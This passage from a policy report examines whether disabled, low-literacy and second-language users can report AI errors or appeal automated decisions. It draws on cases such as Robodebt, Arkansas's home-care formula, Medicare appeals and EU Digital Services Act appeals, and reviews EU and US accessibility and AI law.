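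If the company knew the reporting rates, it could divide the number of reports by them to estimate how many people were harmed, since 8 ÷ 0.02 is 400. But the estimate is very sensitive to the rate. If the company believed that screen reader users reported 4% of harms rather than 2%, it would estimate that 200 screen reader users, or 2% of them, were harmed, and the difference between the groups would disappear. Counts this small also vary by chance. Even if nothing about the chatbot or its users changed, the company could easily get three reports in one period and 14 in the next, which at a 2% reporting rate would put the estimate anywhere from 150 to 700.

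False alarms make this worse. Suppose one in 1,000 unharmed users also sends a report, perhaps after misreading a correct answer. That adds about 88 reports from other users and 10 from screen reader users. Most reports from screen reader users would be mistaken, even though the chatbot harms these users more than others.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes that organisations collect reports about an AI system and act when a pattern emerges, for instance by returning to an earlier version of the model. Eight reports might be too few for anyone to notice a pattern.

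*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal test that flags a group when its share of the reports is well above its share of the users. If a group's share of the reports is at least 1.75 times its share of the users, and the group sends at most 1.25 times as many reports per harm as the average, then its rate of harm must be at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. On real data about vaccine side effects and mortgage decisions, the test flagged groups already known to fare worse.

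This is useful for groups that report a lot. In the invented case, screen reader users are 10% of users and 4% of reports, so the test wouldn't flag them. To see the problem, the company would have to correct for their low reporting rate:

relative harm = (share of reports ÷ share of users) × (average reporting rate ÷ group's reporting rate)

The first bracket is 4.26% ÷ 10%, or 0.43. Overall, people report 188 of 2,200 harms, or 8.5%, so the second bracket is 8.5% ÷ 2%, or about 4.3. The product is 1.8, meaning the chatbot harms screen reader users 1.8 times as often as the average user. Using the first bracket alone would give less than half the average. Dai and colleagues treat estimating reporting rates as a research problem of its own.

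### Learning from duplicate reports

City governments face the same problem with reports of fallen trees. New York's 311 service receives over 3 million reports a year from residents, by phone and online. When few come from a neighbourhood, the city can't tell whether the neighbourhood has few problems or few residents who report them.

*Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) uses repeat reports to separate how often problems occur from how readily residents report them. Once someone has reported a fallen tree, the city knows it is there. If five more people report the same tree the next day, residents are probably quick to report problems, but if nobody else does for a month, other fallen trees nearby may well be unreported.

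To measure this, the researchers start a clock at the first report of each problem and stop it when the city inspects or repairs the damage, or after a fixed period. They leave out the first report because every problem in the records has one, and counting it would make residents everywhere look keener than they are. Then, adding up over all problems of the same type:

reports per day = reports after the first ÷ days on the clock

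If people report independently and at a steady pace, the average wait in days before the first report is 1 divided by the average number of reports per day. The chance that a problem is still unreported after a given number of days is e^(−reports per day × days).

Suppose residents in the north of an invented city made ten further reports over a total of 20 days of observation, and residents in the south made five over 40 days. That is 0.5 reports a day in the north, with an average wait of two days, and 0.125 a day in the south, with an average wait of eight. After eight days, about 2% of the north's problems are still unreported, compared with 37% of the south's. The city can estimate this without sending anyone to look for fallen trees.

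Liu and colleagues applied a more elaborate version to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees, made between 2017 and 2020, allowing for the type of problem, the tree's condition and the risk it posed. The first report of a hazardous tree in poor condition took an average of 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For a typical problem with roots or pavements, it took 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. The pace of reporting differed threefold between some smaller areas.

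In New York, areas with more college graduates reported faster, and areas with more people who hadn't finished high school reported more slowly. The differences were small, around 3% to 4% for a typical step up or down in either share. The researchers didn't study disability or reading skill, and a pattern across neighbourhoods can't show which residents made the reports. They also found large gaps between areas in Chicago, but some of the links with residents' characteristics differed, so New York's pattern doesn't hold everywhere.

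A simple count would have misled the city. Where people reported faster, the number of recorded problems per tree was, if anything, slightly lower.

### What an AI company would need

To copy this method, an AI company would have to recognise when two reports concern the same fault, and record when each report arrived and when the fault was fixed. It would also need to know whether the same person had reported twice, which New York's parks department let the researchers check by giving them anonymised codes. Google and Anthropic separate feedback from users' accounts, so they would first have to remove repeat reports from the same person or attach a similar code.

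The method suits faults that many people come across separately. Liu and colleagues suggest using it for software bugs too, but they warn that it doesn't easily handle private problems such as bed bugs in a flat. The ChatGPT menu that switched on the microphone in July 2026 fits the method, because any number of screen reader users could run into it. A wrong summary of a court ruling in one lawyer's chat is closer to a private problem, because usually only she sees it and nobody else can report it. A company could group similar errors, such as every misread medicine dose, but it would have to assume that they share a cause.

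Reports also have to be independent. After someone describes a bug on a forum for blind users, others may report it because they read the post, or not report it because they assume somebody already has.

Reports per day also depend on how many people encounter a fault, as well as how willing they are to report it. In New York, densely populated areas reported faster, presumably in part because more people walked past each tree. A fault that affects 1,000 screen reader users will draw fewer reports than one that affects a million people, even if everyone is equally willing to report it. To compare the groups' willingness to report, the company would need to know roughly how many screen reader users it has.

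A company could compare reports from the same group over time. Some faults, such as a button without a name, affect almost only screen reader users, so the company can tell who is reporting them without asking anyone to disclose a disability. If duplicate reports of such faults doubled from one a week to two after the company redesigned its feedback form, the new form would probably be part of the reason, as long as the number of screen reader users and the kinds of fault stayed about the same.

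### Checking reports against known errors

Sometimes an organisation later learns exactly whom a problem affected and can compare those people with the ones who complained. *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (Raval, 2020), by an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, makes this comparison for complaints about businesses, using cases in which law enforcement had identified the victims. Complaint rates were much lower in areas where most residents belonged to ethnic minorities.

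Complaint counts alone had suggested otherwise. In *What Determines Consumer Complaining Behavior?* (2016), which covers millions of complaints, Raval found more complaints per person in areas with more Black residents. Both findings can be true if people in these areas run into more bad businesses but are less likely to complain about each one. This explanation is likely but unproven, because the two analyses didn't cover identical areas and complaints.

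An AI company could do something similar whenever it discovers a fault late. If an update made its chatbot misread dates for two days, the company could search its stored conversations for the affected answers and count how many received a thumbs-down. It could also have reviewers check a random sample of conversations to see what share of the errors users had reported. This is more direct than counting duplicates, and it works for private errors. But reviewers would miss errors that only the user can recognise, such as advising a wheelchair user to take a walk.

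Reporting rates would be easiest to compare by language, because conversations already show which language the user wrote in. A company could compare people who write in English with people who write in Swahili without asking them for more information. No company appears to have published such a comparison. It wouldn't identify second-language speakers who write in English, though, and guessing from their mistakes would confuse them with native speakers who write badly.

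### The privacy cost of knowing who is disabled

The company would need to know which users are disabled, and many people prefer to keep that private. It could ask users, but those who answered might differ from those who refused. Some would have good reason to refuse, such as the user whose assistant kept bringing up their caregivers.

A phone app can often detect that a screen reader is on, so the company could record that without asking. This would be worse for privacy than asking, because it would create a record of a probable disability that the person never chose to disclose. It would also be inaccurate. As Williams and Brownlow point out, not everyone who uses a screen reader is blind, and the setting doesn't help identify most people with cognitive disabilities or low literacy. Removing names would help only partly. If just a few people in a small country use a braille display with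 the chatbot, country and device might be enough to identify one of them.

The company could instead recruit a paid panel of disabled people, weak readers and second-language speakers, along with a comparison group, and keep their details separate from ordinary accounts. With their consent, it would add harmless errors to some of their answers without saying which, and count how many they reported. If 200 screen reader users each saw five errors and together reported 20 of the 1,000, their reporting rate would be 2%. People who know they are in a study probably report more than they would in ordinary use, so the true rate might be lower. Because the company would know about every error it had added, it could also ask panel members afterwards whether they had missed an error or had noticed it but been unable to report it.

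## Who appeals against automated decisions, and what happens when they do?

An organisation that refuses someone medical care or closes their account keeps a record of the decision, so it can count how many people appealed and how many won. An AI company, by contrast, has to estimate how many errors its users fail to report. Official figures on appeals cover millions of decisions, but hardly any identify disabled people or people with low literacy. Two government schemes, in Arkansas and Australia, provide more detail about what people had to do to object.

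### Refused health care

Medicare is the US public health insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. Many members get it through Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. Almost all of these members need the insurer's approval before some kinds of care, such as a stay in a nursing facility.

KFF, a US health policy organisation, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that these insurers refused 4.1 million (7.7%) of the 52.8 million prior authorization requests they decided that year, in full or in part. Only 11.5% of the refusals were appealed, but insurers reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals at least in part. The share appealed has risen from 7.5% in 2019, and the success rate has been around 80% or higher every year.

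These figures can't show how well AI makes such decisions. KFF mentions that insurers use AI to review requests, but insurers report only totals for each government contract. They don't separately count refusals in which software played a part, or break the totals down by members' disability, education or language. In 2026 the government is piloting more detailed reporting, broken down by plan and type of service. That might show whether insurers refuse wheelchairs more often than scans, but not whether blind members appeal less often than sighted ones.

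Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, does publish some figures by type of service. KFF gives these for 2022:

| Type of care | Share of refusals appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Non-emergency ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% |
| Certain hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% |
| Certain medical equipment, artificial limbs and supplies | 1.5% | 63.9% |

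The last row matters most to disabled people, because the equipment that needs approval now includes power wheelchairs and artificial legs. Only about one refusal in 67 led to an appeal, though nearly two thirds of the appeals succeeded. People who need this equipment may find it especially hard to appeal. But suppliers may also find it quicker to correct the paperwork and send a new request, which wouldn't count as an appeal.

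### Why a high success rate is not an error rate

The 80.7% covers only the refusals people appealed, so it doesn't establish that Medicare Advantage insurers get four in five of all refusals wrong. Patients with a strong case and a helpful doctor are probably more likely to appeal, so the other refusals may contain fewer mistakes. But a patient who couldn't read the refusal letter may have just as strong a case as one who could.

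The share of all refusals that insurers would reverse if everyone appealed is

(share appealed × success rate) + (share not appealed × share of those that insurers would reverse)

The first part is 0.115 × 0.807, or 9.3%. The second part depends on a number nobody knows:

| Share of unappealed refusals that insurers would reverse | Share of all refusals that insurers would reverse |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9.3% |
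| 10% | 18.1% |
| 50% | 53.5% |
| 80.7% | 80.7% |
| 100% | 97.8% |

KFF's figures fit every row equally well, but they do set a minimum for the number of wrong decisions. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) makes this argument about posts that social media platforms remove. When a platform reverses a removal, it concedes that the removal was wrong, so there must be at least as many wrong removals as reversals, whoever chose to appeal. In the paper's example, a platform with a limit of 3% wrong removals removes a million posts and later reverses 47,000 of the removals, or 4.7%, so it has missed its target. It would have missed the target even if a third of the reversals were mistakes or goodwill gestures. All three authors work for Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and the paper is purely theoretical.

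The minimum is valid only if the appeal is decided on the same evidence as the original denial. If a patient wins because the doctor adds a missing test result, the denial may have been reasonable. KFF also suggests that missing documents may explain some successful appeals. If they explained half, the minimum for Medicare Advantage would fall from 9.3% to about 4.6%.

The minimum error rate is nearly useless for people who seldom appeal. Suppose members who read poorly appeal 2% of their refusals and win 80% of those appeals. Their minimum is 1.6%, even if half of the refusals were wrong. An official who compared 1.6% with 9.3% might think the insurer treated weak readers unusually well. Agarwal and colleagues advise platforms to describe a result like this as uninformative, rather than as evidence that nothing is wrong.

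### Arkansas's formula for home care

Arkansas's ARChoices programme pays for help at home with tasks such as dressing and bathing. Its members have disabilities severe enough to qualify them for a nursing home. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and used their judgement to decide how many hours of help to award. The state then switched to software that sorted people into "resource utilization groups" (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care*, 2018). The software used a fixed formula and did not learn from data.

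Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid of Arkansas told the local broadcaster KHOZ that about half of the eligible members lost hours. An account from his side of the dispute, published by Common Dreams (2025), puts the number facing cuts at about 4,000 of 8,000. The people who sued in state court alleged that the change had reduced care hours by 43% on average, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). A cut of that size would reduce 40 hours of help a week to fewer than 23.

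State officials defended the formula as more objective than the nurses, and said that a substantial percentage of people had gained hours. This could be true, since nurses can be inconsistent and a fairer system would cut some people's hours and increase others'. But *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, an article on the website of IHPI, a University of Michigan health policy institute, reports that recipients said the state couldn't produce data on either increases or cuts.

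Two of the people who went to court were Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease. A 2016 order by the federal judge D.P. Marshall records that the state had reduced the hours of both. Few people with Alzheimer's disease could analyze a sorting formula on their own. Legal Aid represented Ledgerwood, and the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit* reports that Marshall ordered the state to reimburse $8,007.30 for the cost of questioning witnesses before trial. That sum gives some idea of the work involved. A hearing officer, who decides appeals within the state's system, had also overturned the cut in Ledgerwood's hours.

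That decision helped Ledgerwood but left the formula in use. In January 2017 he and six others sued in state court, arguing that the state had given the public too little information about the formula before adopting it. In February a judge stopped the state from using it to cut their hours, but the order covered only the seven plaintiffs, fewer than one in a thousand of the programme's members. The state's supreme court upheld the order that November.

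The wider ruling came in May 2018. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, the court found that the state's public notice had not mentioned the specific nature and significance of the change. A member who read the notice could therefore have missed how their care would change. The court barred the state from using the formula, which had been in use for about two years, until it had adopted the rule properly.

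The court ruled on the notice, not on whether the formula gave people the right number of hours, so the lawsuit didn't establish how often the formula was wrong. Judge Wendell Griffen later held the state in contempt for violating his order and required it to publish statistics as a punishment. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that the state's supreme court overturned the contempt order.

Arkansas then adopted a simpler system that still used algorithms. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by advocates who had fought the first formula, reports that the new system found 30% of the people on the programme ineligible for any care. Many lost their care immediately, before they had a chance to appeal. The advocates say they had warned the state more than 20 times that this was illegal. Losing care first makes a difficult appeal much harder, because a person who needs help to get dressed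 has to prepare the case without that help. In 2023 the state agreed to pay $460,000 to settle a lawsuit by three disabled people and to change its process, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023).

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, sent welfare recipients demands to repay money that many of them didn't owe. The software behind it was very simple. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year:

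assumed income per fortnight = yearly income ÷ 26

But Australia pays benefits according to what someone earns each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports that she earned nothing while on benefits. Her yearly income is 26,000 dollars, so the formula assigns 1,000 dollars to every fortnight, and she appears to have hidden 13,000 dollars of income while on benefits.

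She could have found this mistake with a calculator if the government had shown her how it had calculated the debt. But the letters didn't explain why or how the debt had arisen, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, which summarises the official inquiry's findings. For some periods they didn't include a phone number. Recipients had to check the tax office's information and send in payslips and bank statements online, and staff often couldn't settle the matter by phone or at an office. The department also hired temporary staff who didn't know enough to deal with all the questions.

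Each of these choices would be hard on someone who reads poorly or can't use a website. Madeleine Masterton, who challenged her debt in court, called answering the notice "incomprehensible". She told Victoria Legal Aid that she couldn't imagine what it was like for disabled people or people who spoke another language. She wasn't speaking from experience of those barriers, but the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also recommended allowing for people's lack of digital literacy and explaining processes in plain language. Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet reproduces the recommendations.

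Most people whose cases reached a tribunal did well. In 431 cases the tribunal wasn't satisfied that debts calculated by averaging were accurate, and in another 114 it accepted the method, The Canberra Times reported. The department did not appeal against the decisions it lost in 2017, including those by the tribunal member Terry Carney, but continued averaging other people's incomes. In the inquiry's words, it "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions".

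The tribunal heard only a tiny share of the scheme's cases. The Australian Government's response to the inquiry lists 681,292 income reviews in the phase from early 2017 alone, or 1,250 for each of those 545 tribunal decisions. This ratio isn't an appeal rate, because some reviews produced no debt and some disputes ended before they reached the tribunal.

We can learn more about people who didn't appeal from the Robodebt appeals than from the Medicare ones. An insurer may reverse a refusal because of something in one patient's notes that doesn't apply to anyone else. The tribunal's objection to averaging income, however, applied to everyone whose earnings rose and fell during the year. Once the department knew of that objection, it could have looked for the other people affected without waiting for them to appeal.

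Two years after the Robodebt Royal Commission, the Australian government still collected disputed welfare debts by default, so people had to ask for a pause in repayments. The Australian Council of Social Service criticised this in Open Forum's *Key Robodebt RC recommendations still not implemented two years on*. Someone who had struggled to dispute a debt had to make a second request to avoid repaying it in the meantime.

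### Removed posts and closed accounts

Social media companies handle far more appeals than any welfare office. Agarwal and colleagues write that automated systems decide almost every case within their scope unless the law requires a person to decide. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets users appeal to the platform when it removes a post or suspends an account. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users had appealed against 165 million decisions by February 2026 and that platforms had reversed almost 50 million (30%).

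Reversal rates differ widely between companies. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard's blog post compiling the platforms' official reports for the second half of 2025, gives rates of 9.6% for YouTube, 46.2% for TikTok and 93.5% for the online shop SHEIN. Together, the very large platforms that disclosed outcomes reversed their decisions in 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints. Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing to a "self-graded error rate" that the law provides. But as with Medicare, it covers only people who appealed. YouTube's rate might be lower than TikTok's because it makes fewer mistakes, attracts weaker appeals, or is less willing to admit its mistakes.

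There is also no reliable figure for how many users appeal. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) report in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* that the eight largest social media platforms recorded about 630 million moderation decisions in the same half-year. Dividing Maynard's complaint total by this number would give a misleading appeal rate, because the total also includes complaints about shops and other services. Trujillo and colleagues also found problems with the consistency and completeness of all eight platforms' data.

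Appealing too often can lead to suspension. Platforms imposed 1.65 million suspensions in that half-year for "manifestly unfounded complaints", 1.52 million of them at YouTube. Platforms need some defence against people who flood the system, but someone who misunderstands a rejection and keeps sending the same appeal could look like one of them. The figures don't show how often this happens.

If the platform rejects an appeal, the user can take the dispute to an independent body, but hardly anyone does. Maynard counts 14,989 such disputes in the half-year, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. One of these bodies, which covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube among others, describes its work in Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026). From April 2025 to March 2026, its decisions were as follows:

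| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Agreed with the platform after seeing the content | 1,193 |
| Disagreed with the platform after seeing the content | 1,714 |
| Found for the user because the platform didn't send the content | 7,378 |

Users won 59% of the cases in which the centre could see the content, or 88% if default decisions count as wins. Maynard reports that 85.5% of decided disputes across all such bodies went against the platform, and suggests that stronger cases or lenient self-review by platforms may be the reason. Default decisions probably explain much of the high rate.

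Winning doesn't necessarily get the account back, because the decisions aren't binding. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that users who took cases to User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, got what they wanted 69% of the time with TikTok but under 7% of the time with Meta's platforms. Two of the writers work for User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in platforms using the system more, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

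Account suspensions are especially hard to appeal. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about them, but platforms sent it enough material to review fewer than 150. It sided with the user in 35% of the cases it reviewed. Across all types of dispute, its decisions took 65 days on average, a long time for someone who rarely leaves home and keeps in touch with friends through a Facebook group.

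Many users may not know that these bodies exist. In July 2025 a network of the bodies asked TikTok to make them easier to find, in a way that complied with EU accessibility law. TikTok replied that it expected to make changes by the end of the year. According to Appeals Centre Europe, TikTok didn't respond when the network asked again in December.

A blind person who uses ChatGPT to read their letters may lose that help while they appeal a ban. OpenAI and Anthropic both accept appeals against bans, but to judge how well either process works, an outsider would need to know how many people the company banned, how many appealed and how many got their accounts back.

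### Meta's appeal form

Until recently, people who appealed against Facebook's or Instagram's decisions could do little more than say they disagreed. In October 2025, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) announced the European Commission's preliminary view that Meta did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively. The law firm Slaughter and May explains that users apparently couldn't give reasons or attach evidence. If Instagram removed a photo of a pressure sore that a woman had posted to warn other wheelchair users, she could appeal but not explain why she had posted it, and a reviewer might see only a gruesome picture.

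On 30 November 2026 the European Commission made a set of Meta's promises legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. People who appeal will be able to write in a text box and attach up to three files. Meta also promised to make its tool for reporting illegal content reachable in two clicks instead of the current 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). Users will be able to choose a category such as fraud instead of writing a legal explanation, and Meta will remove messages suggesting that they consult a lawyer first.

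Fewer clicks should help people who use a switch or a screen reader, and categories should help people who can't write a legal argument. The text box will help the woman with the photo but do less for someone who can't write clearly. Attachments could help that person if Meta accepts a voice recording as one of the three files.

Agarwal and colleagues' method counts only reversals based on the original evidence, so it does not cover reversals that depend on this new evidence. Meta could therefore get better at correcting its decisions while its reversal rate becomes harder to interpret.

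The settlement doesn't mean that the Commission found Meta's process lawful. *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the Commission had no open case about Meta's complaint routes as of 4 December 2026, though it could start a new one. Martha Dimitratou, who runs the campaign group Repro Uncensored, told Ströbele Romero that Meta should explain who will examine the evidence and how much of that work it will automate. These details matter because a text box is of little use to people if nobody reads what they write in it.

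On 3 December, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to give users adequate tools for reporting scam advertisements (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The case is still open, and Meta can contest the finding.

### Appeals in less widely used languages

Appeals Centre Europe accepts disputes about content in most EU languages, but users must fill in its form in one of seven of the EU's 24 official languages: Dutch, English, French, German, Italian, Polish or Spanish. Someone in Slovakia can dispute a decision about a post in Slovak, but must explain the problem in another language. Some other bodies cover the gaps. One in Hungary, for instance, works only in Hungarian, though it charges a small fee.

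Lithuania and Slovakia are among the five countries that send the most eligible disputes per person, even though the form is not available in either country's main language. Organisations may account for much of this, at least in Slovakia, where a group called digiQ filed disputes about hate speech that platforms had left online, most of it in Slovak. The centre disagreed with the platform in 84% of the digiQ cases in which it saw the content.

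That suggests platforms miss a lot of hate speech in Slovak, but it doesn't give their error rate, because digiQ chose which posts to dispute. It is also weak evidence about individual users, because someone who writes only Slovak may give up on a form that an organisation with English-writing staff can complete on behalf of many people. A better test would count how many people in each country start the form and how many finish it.

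### Disability and literacy in the records

A single appeal rate can hide a large gap between groups. Suppose a fifth of Medicare Advantage refusals go to members who read poorly. The overall appeal rate would be 11.5% if everyone appealed at that rate, but also if those members appealed 2% of the time and everyone else 13.9%. Insurers would report the same totals in both cases, so KFF's figures can't show which is true. Appeals Centre Europe publishes its results by platform, country and type of rule, so they don't show whether disabled users appeal at a different rate from other users.

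Success rates wouldn't show whether appeal channels reach disabled and low-literacy users, even if organisations broke the rates down by group. If weak readers appeal only when a relative or lawyer takes on the case, they might win more often than everyone else. Someone looking only at their success rate could then think the process suited them particularly well.

Everyone on the Arkansas programme was disabled, so every appeal on record there concerned a disabled person. But a count of those appeals wouldn't distinguish Ledgerwood, who had a legal aid lawyer, from someone who wrote to the state alone. To find out whether people can appeal without a lawyer, the state would also have to record who helped them.

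## What do laws and standards require of these channels?

A blind person has a legal right to complain about an AI system's answer only if the law requires someone to provide a feedback channel and someone to make it accessible. Lawmakers have mostly put these two duties in separate laws. Disability laws require accessible websites, whether or not the sites take complaints. Laws on AI and online platforms require complaint routes, but they describe them in words like "user-friendly" and set no technical standard.

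The two duties overlap fairly well when someone appeals to a public body online, but hardly at all when a general chatbot makes an ordinary mistake. None of the EU and US laws below clearly entitles a user to an accessible thumbs-down button. The fullest set of requirements is in a voluntary Canadian standard.

In the table, "high-risk" AI means systems that the EU regards as especially sensitive because of their purpose, such as deciding who gets welfare benefits, or because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

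| Rule | Who must act | What they owe | Takes effect | Do the two duties meet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 16(l) | Suppliers of high-risk AI | An accessible system | 2 Dec 2027 or 2 Aug 2028 | No duty to offer a channel |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(5) | Suppliers, and some organisations that use AI | Accessible notices that AI is involved | 2 Aug 2026 | No duty to offer a channel |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Suppliers of high-risk AI | Monitoring after sale | With the high-risk rules | Neither duty |
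| EU AI Act, Article 85 | Market surveillance authorities | A route for complaints about breaches | 2 Aug 2026 | Only through other laws |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Organisations that decide with high-risk AI | A clear explanation on request | In practice, 2 Dec 2027 | No technical standard |
| Digital Services Act (EU) | Services that host users' content | Reporting tools and, on platforms, appeals | 17 Feb 2024 | No technical standard |
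| GDPR (EU) | Organisations that handle personal data | Correction, and safeguards for fully automated decisions | 25 May 2018 | Plain language, but no technical standard |
| Web Accessibility Directive (EU) | Public bodies | Accessible sites and a way to report accessibility faults | Sites 2020, apps 2021 | Yes, for accessibility faults |
| European Accessibility Act | Businesses offering listed products and services | Accessible products and services | 28 June 2025 | Only where support services exist |
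| ADA web rule (US) | State and local governments | Sites and apps that meet WCAG 2.1 AA | 26 Apr 2027 or 26 Apr 2028 | Yes, for any online channel they offer |
| Section 508 (US) | Federal agencies | Technology that meets WCAG 2.0 AA | 18 Jan 2018 | Yes, for any online channel they offer |
| Memorandum M-25-21 (US) | Federal agencies | Human review and appeals for high-impact AI | 3 Apr 2026 | Through Section 508 |
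| SB 53 (California) | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A way for the public to report critical incidents | 1 Jan 2026 | Only through other laws |
| CAN-ASC-6.2 (Canada) | Organisations that adopt it | Accessible feedback, replies and appeals | Published Dec 2025, voluntary | Yes |

### The EU's AI Act

Article 16(l) of the European Union's AI Act, which *AI Act Documents* reproduces, requires suppliers of high-risk systems to meet the accessibility requirements of two older EU directives. The Act is taking effect in stages, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this requirement to 2 December 2027 for systems with listed purposes such as welfare, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.

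Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. A welfare office that buys inaccessible software in November 2027 could therefore use it for nearly three years without a breach of the AI Act.

If a high-risk system has a button for reporting mistakes, the button is presumably part of the system, so Article 16(l) requires it to be accessible. But the article doesn't require a feedback channel, so a supplier could also comply by leaving the button out.

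The article's scope is also open to argument. It requires compliance "in accordance with" directives that cover public bodies' websites and a list of consumer products and services. On a narrow reading, it applies only to systems those directives already cover, and so adds very little. The AI Act's preamble supports a broader reading, because it calls full compliance with accessibility requirements essential and states that suppliers should build accessibility in from the start. *EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, also treats the article as more than a cross-reference.

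Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act has required suppliers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Article 50(5), which the 2026 amendments did not change, requires this notice to meet "the applicable accessibility requirements". A screen reader user should therefore be able to find out that the "adviser" on a website is a chatbot, but the notice doesn't have to explain how to complain about the chatbot.

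Under Article 72 of the EU AI Act, suppliers of high-risk systems must keep collecting and analysing information about how their systems perform after sale. They don't have to invite reports from the public or check who isn't reporting problems. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that the European Commission no longer has to issue a binding template for the monitoring plans, but must publish guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027. The Commission could use that template to ask suppliers how disabled people can report faults, though suppliers could probably ignore the question.

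Article 85 of the AI Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, lets anyone who has grounds to think the Act has been broken complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products. Where one company makes both the chatbot and the model behind it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the Commission's AI Office now handles enforcement and can act on these complaints. A blind user could complain that a chatbot's notice that it is an AI was inaccessible, but usually not that the chatbot misread a medicine label, because a wrong answer doesn't in itself break the Act.

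Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in decisions that seriously affect them. The organisation that made the decision has to provide the explanation. Although an explanation isn't an appeal, it can show people what to appeal against. A similar law in Australia would have helped Robodebt recipients, whose letters didn't explain how the debt had arisen, if it had covered a formula as simple as the one used.

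The right to an explanation has formally applied since August 2026, but it depends on the definition of high-risk systems, which doesn't apply until December 2027. Someone who demands an explanation today probably won't get one. The article also doesn't specify whether an explanation must be clear to the person who asked for it or only to an average reader.

### Platforms and personal data

The Digital Services Act requires services that host users' content to offer an online tool for reporting illegal material. Platforms must also let users appeal free of charge for at least six months after a moderation decision, and they can't decide those appeals by software alone. The reporting tool and the appeal process must both be "easy to access" and "user-friendly". The law mentions disabled people's needs in a separate article on voluntary codes of conduct.

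It also helps explain why reporting forms are demanding. The reporting tool has to make it easy to submit a reasoned explanation, the exact web address, a name and email address, and a statement of good faith. A company may accept a vaguer report, but it has a weaker duty to act if the report doesn't make the illegality clear. So even if the man at Level 1 manages to send a report, it may have less legal force than a fluent writer's.

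These rules fit chatbots poorly because lawmakers wrote them for material that people store or share, such as a public link to a ChatGPT conversation. A wrong answer that only one user sees is usually legal, and it comes from the chatbot rather than another user.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is more useful to people like Holmen, whom ChatGPT falsely described as a murderer. It gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, and an organisation must normally respond within a month. The request doesn't have to be in writing, so somebody who can't write one could make it by telephone, though it would be harder to prove later. An organisation can demand more proof of identity only if it has reasonable doubts about who is asking.

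The GDPR also requires organisations to use "clear and plain language" when they explain these rights and answer requests. This serves people with low literacy better than WCAG level AA does. But the GDPR's requirement for an "easily accessible form" doesn't include a test that a screen reader user could cite.

*Protecting persons with disabilities in a digitised world*, an article by the campaign group Privacy International, discusses the GDPR's right not to be subject to fully automated decisions. When an exception to this right applies, a person can generally still ask for human review, give their side and contest the result. An organisation can't avoid these rules by having an employee approve every result without thinking. Privacy International notes that an Amsterdam court ruled in 2023 that a system still counted as fully automated when human involvement was purely symbolic. The EU's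 highest court held the same year that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

If a caseworker actually weighs the score against other evidence, this right doesn't apply and the person has to rely on ordinary appeals. That is reasonable in principle, since a human has already considered the case, but a claimant can't easily tell how much thought the caseworker gave it.

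### Public websites and consumer services

In EU law, the Web Accessibility Directive comes closest to joining the duty to provide a feedback channel with the duty to make it accessible. It requires public bodies to make their websites and apps accessible and to publish an accessibility statement for each. According to *How to contact organisations with inaccessible websites and apps?*, the statement must list what isn't accessible and link to a feedback mechanism where people can report a barrier or request information in a form they can use. Each EU country must also have an enforcement procedure for inadequate responses. A feedback form on a public body's website must itself be accessible.

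The directive entitles people to report accessibility problems but not wrong answers. A blind resident can use the feedback mechanism to report that a button in a town's benefits chatbot has no label a screen reader can read, but no one has a right under the directive to report that the chatbot gave the wrong income limit.

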